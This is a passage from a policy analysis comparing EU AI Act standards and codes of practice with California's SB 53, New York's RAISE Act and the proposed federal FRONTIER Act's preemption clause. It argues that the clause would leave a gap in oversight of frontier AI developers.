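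A company may ignore the standard and show another way that it complies, but this is riskier and usually costs more. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, a company may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor.

The presumption turns a committee's text into something close to law. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public had an overriding interest in free access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. OMB's circular raises the same concern about access to private standards used in American regulations.

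The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed that deadline by a wide margin. Legislators were still rewriting the Act when work began. The committees also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it helps an organisation manage its own risks, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of people outside it. Agreeing on how a product should respect fundamental rights was also new to engineers. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by having small groups finish the late drafts and skipping the final vote on texts already approved in an earlier vote. This saved time but sacrificed some of the consensus that is supposed to make their standards legitimate.

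Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other guidance were ready or a final deadline passed. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. In May 2026 their negotiators agreed on December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The delay of more than a year is a drawback of making the law depend on standards written by a committee. Europe could instead have enforced the vague requirements as they stood, or had the Commission write its own specifications, which the Act allows when standards are late.

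The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models, began to apply in August 2025, before any harmonised standard existed. The AI Office, part of the Commission, organised a code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted it in under a year, with comments from about a thousand participants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance until a standard exists, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

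The AI Office also has powers that the US center lacks. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and get access to a model so that its own staff or outside experts can test it. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to obey the Act.

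### California and New York enforce companies' own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns more than $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer must explain how it uses national and international standards and industry best practices, which thresholds it applies, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer must then follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

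SB 53 solves one problem with the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024, which is that no one could enforce them. Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model that raises novices' success at hacking by more than 5 percentage points. If it then releases a model that raises success by 8 points, it has broken the law, even though the company set the limit and the legislature did not.

The same company could have written 20, or promised only to "consider" the results. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a company more for breaking a strict promise than for keeping a weak one. It doesn't require an outside audit, though the company must describe how it uses outside assessors. The attorney general would have to find violations mainly from published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers,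 whom the law protects.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the Act only after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that adds outside audits.

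### Could preemption leave a gap?

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at these laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois measures as examples. The clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but most of the federal duties that would replace the state ones would start later. The table shows what would happen if the bill became law on 1 March 2027.

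| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States lose the power to enforce the preempted rules; federal reports on new models begin |
| By 28 August 2027 | Minimum requirements, licensing rules and a channel for reporting incidents |
| By 1 March 2028 | Large developers publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors |
| August 2028 or later | Very large developers must have a licensed auditor |
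| Up to six months after that | The auditor's first assessment is due |

For a year, California could not enforce its rules on frameworks and the federal version would not yet apply. For up to six months, companies might have nowhere to send the incident reports that federal law required. The last two dates would slip if the first licence were not issued as soon as the rules were, for example because nobody qualified for one. European experience suggests that deadlines like these slip. Khan made the same objection to OpenAI's blueprint.

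The clause might not work as the sponsors intend. It stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court could read "new" to exclude duties that already existed when Congress acted. California's law would then survive, perhaps after years of litigation. The clause is also limited to laws on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports. A state could apparently still forbid the release of a model above some level of danger, but could not require an outside test of whether a model had reached that level.

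The earlier draft would have preempted more state laws than the FRONTIER Act, since it covered any state law specifically about developing AI models. But its preemption and main federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, while the FRONTIER Act's preemption is permanent.

Supporters of preemption reply that a patchwork of state laws is expensive and that, in Obernolte and Trahan's words, "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." The cost argument is so far weak for frontier models. California's and New York's laws differ mostly in deadlines and penalties, and a company can satisfy both by writing one framework and reporting every incident within 72 hours. The main duties apply only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, so they do not burden start-ups. A framework published in California also helps protect people everywhere,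 because developers generally sell the same model in every state.

The cost would rise quickly if states set technical requirements. One state might require a test with human novices and another an automated benchmark, with different pass marks. If each state also licensed its own auditors, a developer could need many assessments of the same model, and the few people able to do them would repeat one another's work. Testing whether a model can help with weapons also requires classified information that states do not have. These are good reasons for using a single federal standard once one exists.

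None of this justifies canceling the state laws a year early. Congress could avoid the gap by adding a sentence to the preemption clause that keeps each state duty in force until the federal duty replacing it takes effect. Companies would face overlapping rules for about a year, which they can already manage, and the state duties would still protect the public if a federal standard were late.
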